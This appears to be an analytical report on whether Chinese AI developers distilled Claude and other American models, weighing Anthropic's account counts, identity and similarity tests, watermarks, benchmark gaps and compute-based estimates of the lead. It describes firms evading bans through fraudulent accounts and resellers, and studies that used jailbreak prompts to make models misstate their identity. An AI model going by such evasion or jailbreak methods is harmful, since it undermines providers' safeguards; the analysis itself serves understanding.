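| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces; answers to its own users' requests |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Reasoning traces; answers to its own users' requests |
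| September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Reasoning traces, mostly cleaning them; grading; cybersecurity skills |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | New answers to its users' coding sessions; practice environments; grading |

The periods differ so much in length that the totals are a poor guide to who used Claude most heavily. DeepSeek's total in September is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. Alibaba averaged at least 1.6 million a day and peaked at nearly 3 million. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the periods. They may be the times when it was watching a particular group of accounts, in which case the campaigns could have lasted longer.

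DeepSeek's figures also rose between the two disclosures, from 150,000 exchanges to more than 12 million in two weeks. The counts alone don't show whether DeepSeek used Claude much more or Anthropic got better at detecting that use.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February disclosure with high confidence by comparing network addresses, account infrastructure and the details attached to requests. In some cases, it says, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence could be very strong, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of it.

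The prompts also differed from normal use. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. A customer might well write that once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all asking for the same narrow skill, look much more like someone building a training set.

According to the February disclosure, Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Its engineers evidently expected to learn more from it than from the older one. This fits the dependence prediction, but switching to a better teacher that is already on sale takes little effort, so even a small expected benefit would justify it.

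Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and converted it into examples for supervised fine-tuning, which it used in training its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 disguised accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

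Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude as a programming assistant to help build its model-development software, create tasks for reinforcement learning and study new model designs. This is not distillation, but a trailing company that lost access to Claude would lose this help too, and its research might slow down even if it had plenty of training examples.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu distilled from the models of two American companies. It turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had the other company's best model solve them, and then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic counted only the requests to Claude, so its figure leaves out whatever Zhipu collected from the other company.

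Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from vendors that had recorded other people's use of Claude through apps and reselling services. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges for training, since the service did not offer MiniMax's own models. The inference is reasonable, but MiniMax could also have wanted the resale revenue.

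### Users' own sessions as prompts

To distill a model, a developer needs good questions as well as a strong model to answer them. Questions from examinations and websites are a poor match for what people ask a coding assistant to do, but companies with popular models have a large supply of realistic requests from their own users. According to Anthropic's September disclosure, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their users' requests to Claude and trained on its responses.

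Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude in real time from people who thought they were using Kimi, sent them Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Over one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 30,000 requests a day, roughly an eighth of the average daily traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

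DeepSeek selected people who used its models inside particular programming tools and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. The requests contained internal documents from a Chinese technology company and working login details for a Russian government database. The users probably did not know that an American company was receiving their requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered some of the reasoning that Anthropic withholds from customers.

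Xiaomi sent requests to Claude only after its own MiMo models had answered them. It saved its users' sessions, replayed them to Claude and used the results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period partly to attract programmers whose sessions it could use. The evidence is mainly that most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. A free trial is also a normal way to promote a new model, so Xiaomi may have decided to use the sessions only afterwards.

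If Anthropic is right, losing access to Claude would have affected some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers immediately, before it had any effect on training. Tests of these companies' online services could also have made their models look more capable than they were whenever Claude was answering. A tester could rule this out by downloading the weights and running the model separately.

The practice also links distillation to the displacement prediction. If a follower gained users after a restriction on American models, those users would give it more realistic questions. It would still need answers, either from a teacher model or from its own successful attempts.

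### Kimi K3 and the Chinese response

The US government's most prominent accusation concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, days before the model's expected public release, White House AI adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a special platform to distill American models on a large scale. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that Moonshot was accused of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

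Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The lack of evidence was the better objection, because technical innovation would not rule out distillation. A developer can design a new kind of model and still train it on Claude's answers.

Anthropic's September disclosure supports only part of the White House accusation. Anthropic says that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale between May and July. But it says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus models, and it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes in detail was Zhipu's. Moonshot may well have trained K3 partly on Opus, but Anthropic has published no evidence that Moonshot used Fable.

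China's commerce ministry said that claims of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress those companies, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The ministry was responding to earlier charges from American security agencies, before Anthropic's September disclosure, so it did not address the counts or methods described there.

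### From exchanges to training data

An exchange can be anything from a one-word verdict on an answer to many pages of reasoning. To get a sense of what Anthropic's February counts might amount to, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together made 16.4 million exchanges, which gives

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164 \text{ billion tokens}$$

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410 \text{ billion tokens}$$

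Lambert gives a range of 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team's open model Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he says a developer could build a set like that from a teacher's outputs in this way. The two companies' exchanges would therefore contain about 8 to 20 times as much text. Lambert considers a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's very reasonable, and thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model after pre-training.

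Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times as many as Olmo 3's set. Alibaba seems unlikely to have fine-tuned Qwen on that much text. It may have discarded most of the text, used many exchanges for other purposes, or received much shorter responses than Lambert assumes.

The amount of text depends heavily on response length. Lambert's lower figure is plausible for hard mathematics, since it is close to R1's average of 8,800 tokens. In agentic coding, which MiniMax wanted most, each command or file edit can be a separate exchange, and the response may be short. If the average were 500 tokens (an invented figure), the 16.4 million exchanges would contain only 8.2 billion tokens of new text, less than half of Olmo 3's set.

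Many exchanges also never became training examples. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean reasoning traces it had already collected. A single cleaning process accounted for 770,609 exchanges. DeepSeek asked Claude to score answers against detailed criteria, and Xiaomi used it to tidy long conversations and judge answer quality.

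Lambert describes most distillation as running a great deal of text through a model to get a small amount of very good training data. A count in the millions may therefore represent a fairly small dataset, though it could still be valuable, as the 1,000 selected examples in *s1* were.

Small counts are just as hard to interpret. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on V4, the large model DeepSeek was then expected to release, and that a small team probably generated them. He is probably right about the effect on a model of that size, but 150,000 exchanges is still 150 times the number of examples in the *s1* set. The effect depends on the student model, the skill being taught and how the examples were selected, and Anthropic's counts don't show any of these.

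### Limits of the companies' records

A record of requests doesn't by itself show whether the follower trained on the responses, discarded them or kept them for a later model. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in three named Qwen versions, but doesn't explain how it knows. It may have learned this from Alibaba's own use of Claude. In SenseTime's case, engineers had Claude write the distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's records could include the training code itself, which would be much better evidence than a count of requests.

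Even with the training code, one could not tell how much the model improved because of Claude. Anthropic claimed in February that the apparently rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It did not publish the scores or the size of the student model, and without them readers can infer little about those companies' largest models.

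The counts certainly miss some distillation. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success", and have to balance prevention against making their products easy to use. When a follower buys transcripts from a reseller, Anthropic sees what look like requests from the reseller's customers. Followers also use several American models, as Zhipu did, but each American company sees only its own traffic. Lambert thinks the February figures are a small fraction of the synthetic data that developers generate with American companies' services.

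The totals could also include exchanges that had little to do with distillation. Resellers mix requests from AI developers with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic has to decide which traffic belongs to whom. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so even an engineer there who wants help with ordinary programming has to use a disguised account. Anthropic does not say whether its total for Alibaba leaves out requests for research and programming help.

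The American companies have an interest in making these accusations. They have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge for their best services, as NDTV notes in its report on OpenAI's memo, and Chinese open-weight models are cheaper competitors. OpenAI and other American developers also face lawsuits over protected material in their own training data, which CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* calls ironic. The irony has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleges, and self-interest doesn't make the accusations false. The accused have an equally obvious reason to deny them. But because Anthropic has a stake in the matter, its specific claims, such as dates, account numbers and model names, are more useful than its general statements about how much Chinese developers owe to American ones.

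Policy goals may also have shaped the presentation. Lambert suspects that Anthropic listed DeepSeek first in February because Americans know its name, although its count was by far the smallest. In the same disclosure, Anthropic argues for export controls on advanced chips. It says that followers need chips to distil on a large scale, and that people wrongly take their progress as proof that the controls have failed.

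Lambert sees a different connection between chips and distillation. A follower that cannot buy enough chips can still pay for access to a closed model, whose answers are computed on someone else's hardware. He thinks getting around a ban on access is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Both accounts can be true, since a follower needs its own chips to train the student model but can get the training data from a teacher model running on other chips. On Lambert's account, though, tighter chip controls would give followers more reason to distil.

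## Evidence from outside the accusing companies

Chinese papers and company documents confirm that developers in China train models on the outputs of American models. Most of the projects they describe used old models to train small ones, so they reveal little about the leading Chinese models. Those leading models resemble Claude and ChatGPT in some ways, but AI-written text on the web could explain much of the resemblance. They also tend to do worse on unpublished tests than on public ones, although some have beaten the model they allegedly learned from.

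### What Chinese developers publish

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Some companies now write software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material. The Straits Times published the November 2026 report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

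In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents.

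*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviews dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026, mainly on research with military or security links. At Xidian University, for example, researchers working with a police counterterrorism laboratory had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight responses to each question, then corrected the weaker ones by hand. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a military unit that could not use an outside service for classified code, so it trained a Chinese model on GPT-3.5's summaries of software and could then summarise code inside its own network.

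The Military Times article reports an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Reuters took most of them from Cheung's collection and added about two dozen, so its review is not independent of his. But Reuters did verify the papers, which is useful because several of Cheung's endnotes don't match his descriptions. For example, he cites a paper on federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model, to show that Chinese researchers hide distillation from a teacher's owner. That paper is about using distillation to disguise sabotage of the shared model, not about copying Claude or GPT.

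The reviews show that the practice is common, but neither estimates what share of Chinese AI projects use American outputs. Some of the documents describe distillation without an American teacher model. One military university used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. In its policies, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but it doesn't tell companies to distil American models. Cheung finds that most distillation for public security seems to start from Chinese models.

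None of this shows that a flagship model depends on an American teacher. The Shanghai team started with a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already finished, so the team's training on o1's answers may have improved its own version but could not have affected Alibaba's. Alibaba's paper is more relevant because it comes from a leading developer, but it too concerns small models, which seem to need a teacher more than very large ones do.

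However, a company that had trained its best model on Claude against Anthropic's rules would be unlikely to publish that fact. Cheung also points out that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so these papers describe experiments with the American models of 2023 and 2024. He therefore treats his findings as a minimum, but still concludes that distillation's role in Chinese AI "is not decisive".

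People with better access disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Public documents can't settle the disagreement because they don't describe how developers trained these models.

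### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

A distilled model may carry traces of its teacher. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for one of the most obvious traces, a model identifying itself by another model's name. Developers usually train chatbots to identify themselves correctly, so the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around such training, and counted how often each model identified itself as a different known model.

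Lee and colleagues used jailbreak prompts to test whether models would make false claims about their identity. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each did so in 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. About a third of Qwen-Max's false claims involved Claude. Some of the jailbreaks may have suggested the wrong answer, since they asked the model to play a role or mentioned other companies. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7% when the researchers counted only prompts without words related to identity.

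This experiment, which Cheung cites as proof that Chinese models have learned from Western ones, can't support that conclusion. The highest rate in one of the comparisons, 29%, belongs to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. After that training the rate was 8%, and for Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 21% to zero. The rate may therefore depend more on how thoroughly a developer taught the model its own name than on where the training data came from.

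Asking models who made them also misses known cases of distillation. Microsoft deliberately used GPT outputs to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 did not have the highest rate of false claims about its maker. It mostly answered that Microsoft had made it, sometimes together with OpenAI. A developer that distils in secret could clean its data in the same way.

Newer models make the same mistake without a jailbreak. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey of 102 models, used ordinary questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its replies and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Kimi K2.5 also introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

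American models also misidentify themselves. When asked in Chinese what model it was, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered once that it was ChatGPT and once that it was DeepSeek. Kilo, a company that sells access to many models, discusses reports that Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen in Chinese, and notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the model was trained on Qwen's outputs.

How often a model names itself correctly depends heavily on the language of the question. In *Data Explorer*, a survey by ZenMux, another model reseller, Opus 4.8 named itself correctly 100% of the time in German but only 67% in Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did so 95% of the time in Chinese and 26% in Korean. A model that has not learned its own name well in a language seems to give the name of whichever assistant is most familiar from its training text.

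A 39% rate still needs more explanation than an occasional slip would. Web text might well lead a model to call itself ChatGPT, the most famous chatbot, but it is less likely to make a model call itself Claude when greeted in English. Kimi's use of the name fits Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale. However, a few thousand badly filtered examples might be enough to teach a model the name, so this is weak evidence of how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude. *STEMMA* (2026), which tested models with different prompts, also found that their false claims about their identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

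### Models that give similar answers

Lee and colleagues also gave the same reasoning, mathematics and general questions to GPT-4o and 11 other models. A language model then rated how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The table shows these ratings beside the identity test results.

| Model | Claimed to be another model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
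|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 25% | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0% | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 4.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost never | 3.74 |
| Doubao-Pro | Almost never | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8% | 3.63 |

An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, so the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3 resembled GPT-4o almost as closely as that version did. But the two tests gave different results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which never used another model's name and still gave some of the most GPT-like answers. The choice of measure also matters, since by a simple count of shared word pairs, DeepSeek-V3 (0.220) was hardly more similar to GPT-4o than Doubao was (0.216).

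Reasoning models give a better check, because DeepSeek openly trained several small models on R1's outputs. If the similarity rating detects distillation, these students should score very high against R1. On mathematics problems they scored only 3.2 to 3.8. R1 itself scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's full o1 model (4.50). Since known distillation produced much lower scores, R1's score can't be strong evidence for OpenAI's accusation. Two capable models that solve the same problem correctly will often write similar solutions, while a small student that gets it wrong will not.

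Similar opinions are just as hard to interpret. Amplifying asked Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to choose software and online services for a project. In English, vendors that mainly serve China got 0.7% of Claude's recommendations, 0.9% of Kimi's and 1.8% of GLM's. In Chinese, the shares rose to 19.8%, 25.8% and 30.5%. The Chinese models may have picked up Claude's preferences, but Claude's recommendations also changed with the language, so all three could have learned what people recommend on English and Chinese websites.

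The October 2026 Economist article in Hindustan Times also reports, with a chart, that Chinese models bear a "measurable resemblance" to American ones, but the text doesn't explain the measurement. The resemblance supports the case for distillation only if the measure distinguishes models trained on American models' outputs from models trained on the same web pages as the American ones.

### Separating distillation from AI-written web text

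A developer can unintentionally collect another company's model outputs from web pages, as DeepSeek says it did for V3. This would explain why the base versions of Llama and Qwen misidentified themselves more often than the finished versions. Developers can also add a teacher model's outputs to pre-training data on purpose, so accidental collection may not be the full explanation.

Web text can leave recognisable traces in a model. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI had collected web pages containing those phrases. After the same researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on only 6,400 state-scripted news examples, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. So a fairly small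 amount of text can visibly change a model's answers, whether it came from a website or a closed model.

A watermark could distinguish the two sources. The teacher's owner makes the model favour a secret set of tokens, too slightly for a reader to notice. A student trained on the marked text may pick up the same preference, which the owner can detect in the student's answers. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this by having a watermarked teacher write continuations of 40,000 short passages, about 20 million tokens in total, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The student picked up the watermark. A control student, trained on an unmarked teacher's continuations of the same passages, set off false alarms only slightly more often than the intended 1%.

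That control shows that the method can identify a student, but followers' models would also pick up an ordinary watermark from public web pages. The owner could avoid this by giving suspicious accounts a separate watermark. Little of the text sent to those accounts would end up on public pages, so a follower's model that showed the separate watermark would almost certainly have learned from that text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) develops marks of this general kind, meant to let owners detect when others train on their outputs.

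Cheung reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese models. This could be the best evidence of distillation outside the companies' own logs, but Cheung gives no details of the test. If the American models marked every customer's answers, the Chinese models might have picked up the mark from answers posted on the web. A mark added only to answers sent to suspicious accounts would be far more convincing. Even then, it would prove that a developer trained on those answers, but not how much they improved its model.

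### Scores on public and unpublished tests

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance, but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". An imperfect copy can still be unauthorised, so this admission doesn't undercut the memo's accusation of theft, contrary to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Outsiders can test the memo's claim about performance, because if it is right, distilled models should do noticeably worse on questions their developers have never seen.

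Open-weight models in general follow this pattern. *How far behind are open models?* (Tveit Ihle, 2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each score, such as 40% or 45%, it measured the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available.

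Part of the difference may come from how the tests work. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath problems, which may have helped its models on one of the private tests. But these factors probably don't explain all of a difference of about four months. Tveit Ihle suspects that developers of open models train too closely on the kinds of questions in public tests. They could do that without distilling another model, so the difference doesn't show that distillation is the cause.

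In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It considered two of them uncontaminated because developers could not have trained on them, including ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. A reader's comment on Tveit Ihle's post gives CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results as 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. On a hacking test, CAISI measured 32%, 46% and 71%, in the same order. These results fit the memo only if V4 learned much from Claude or GPT, and the exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek by then were probably too few to matter much.

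*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives the clearest counterexample. Lebovic had models look for and exploit ten unpublished security weaknesses that his team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6. Alibaba's previous large model, Qwen 3.5, had done much worse on the same test despite good public scores, so the improvement was recent.

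The test covered only ten tasks in one field, and Lebovic notes that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still outperformed GLM 5.1. If safety training made Opus 4.6 reluctant to hack, its score would also understate its ability. The Qwen result is perhaps more informative, because Anthropic later accused Alibaba of training Qwen 3.6 on Claude's reasoning. If both Anthropic and Lebovic are right, a distilled model can outperform its teacher on real tasks that neither developer could have prepared for.

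Other unpublished tests also give mixed results. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that GLM 5.2 was four months behind on a broad index, but seven months behind on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions. Yet GLM 5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on an office-work test that was too new for Zhipu to have trained on. The company Gradient ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, on private professional tests in finance, law and other fields. Moonshot denies building K3 through distillation.

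Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, but their skills are real. GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

The memo is therefore right that public benchmarks tend to flatter Chinese models, but wrong to treat it as a rule that distilled models are worse than their teachers. The test scores also don't show where a model's ability came from. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, although strongly critical of Chinese developers, acknowledges that benchmark results can't separate those developers' own engineering gains from what they took from American models.

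## Estimates of how many months distillation saves

A few researchers have tried to estimate how many months distillation saves. The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is that American developers' extra computing power would put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers, but distillation cancels about half of that lead. The remaining six or seven months are close to the gap that testers observe, but the evidence for how much distillation contributes is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

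### The measured gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models in general, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Government testers get similar numbers but disagree about the trend. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute's estimate was six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's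 *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an index from the private testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Some of the disagreement comes from converting scores into months. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in August and scores between an American model from January and another from May. The frontier passed the Chinese model's level between January and May, so the gap is between three and seven months. scaling01 reports both limits in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and adds an estimate from the long-run trend. The trend smooths out the jumps between releases, but it would also hide a real change in the speed of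 progress.

The gap also depends on when companies release models. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released newer models. In Epoch's scores, Alibaba's best Qwen model was about two points behind the leading American model in late July 2025. The best Chinese score barely changed for the rest of the year, and by December it was almost nine points behind.

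Each score is also uncertain by about three points either way. The frontier rose by about one point a month between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the error on a single model's score equals roughly three months of progress. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open-weight models and the frontier in 2026 would have been an eight-month lag, but Epoch's average was four months. Either the frontier had sped up or it had jumped shortly before many of the comparisons. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a model only four months behind can still be much less capable.

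More recent scores look worse for Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed the tests in its index, and the new ones were harder on Chinese models, so the change explains part of the apparent decline.

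### Models that developers hold back

Nearly all of these measurements use public release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this makes the American lead look shorter than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

The estimated lag can vary greatly depending on whether it is counted from a closed model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored slightly lower on Epoch's index, came out in November 2025, almost seven months after o3's release but ten and a half months after its announcement. The released o3 may have been better than the version OpenAI first described, so the true lag could lie in between.

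The internal gap matters most to a government that wants to know who is ahead, but the public gap is more relevant to distillation, since a follower can't collect answers from a model that isn't on sale. An estimate of how many months distillation saves needs to use the same kind of gap throughout, and this affects IFP's figure.

### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

As ChinaTalk describes IFP's calculation, leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP uses the historical relationship between computing power and ability to estimate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models trained on R1's answers.

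A simple formula reproduces these numbers. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so doubling either has the same effect. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much effective compute as the follower, and each side's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after $t$ years, when $g^t = R$. In months, the lead is

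$$L = 12\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

With $R = 16$ and $L = 13$, $\ln g$ is about 2.56, so $g$ is about 13. IFP's first two numbers are therefore consistent only if effective compute grows about thirteenfold each year.

If distillation makes a follower's compute go $k$ times as far, it saves $12 \ln k / \ln g$ months. To recover half of a lead, $k$ must be the square root of $R$, which is 4 when $R$ is 16. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, so IFP probably reasons in roughly this way. The agreement doesn't confirm that $g$ is 13, though, because recovering half of the lead from a sixteenfold compute advantage takes a fourfold gain at any growth rate.

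Thirteenfold annual growth is plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly methods improve, all between about three and four times a year. By Epoch's rough figures, xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, or about 3.9 times more each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a $g$ of 12 to 16. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Using GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 gives a $g$ of about 5 or 6 and an expected lead of 18 to 21 months.

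### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the lead that the formula gives for different compute ratios and growth rates.

| American compute advantage | $g = 5$ | $g = 13$ | $g = 80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12.0 months | 7.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 times | 17.2 months | 10.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 16 times | 20.7 months | 13.0 months | 7.6 months |

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States a fivefold advantage over China, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives it a tenfold one. Both compare the countries rather than their leading developers. National totals include chips that companies use for other purposes or divide among many developers, so IFP's comparison of leading developers is more relevant to who trains the best model.

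Even for single developers, the ratio $R$ depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but only 4.4 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At $g = 13$, a ratio of 4.4 gives a lead of seven months, which would explain the whole observed gap without any distillation. Total compute is still the better measure, because developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on the final training run, as Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. But a different choice of $R$ could remove the discrepancy that distillation is supposed to explain.

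IFP's estimate of the saving from distillation would also be too high if Chinese developers had chips that IFP didn't count. McGuire recounts the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If Chinese developers had twice the compute that IFP counted, the American compute advantage would be eightfold and the expected lead 9.7 months. Half of the saving that IFP attributes to distillation would then come from the extra chips.

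The last column of the table is based on an estimate of much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Berkeley research institute MIRI, estimates how much less compute is needed each year to reach a level of ability that has already been achieved. One way of averaging gives a 60-fold reduction per year and another gives 16-fold. The author expects a reduction of about 20-fold over the next year. If compute also grew fourfold, $g$ would be 80 and a sixteenfold advantage would be worth only 7.6 months.

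MIRI's measure may already include the effect of distillation, because later models may reach an old level of ability with less compute partly by learning from the models that reached it first. If so, the measure can't show that the effect is small, even though it again seems to leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI analysis objects that the result depends mainly on two or three models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute inefficiently. Later models easily did better, which makes progress look faster than it was.

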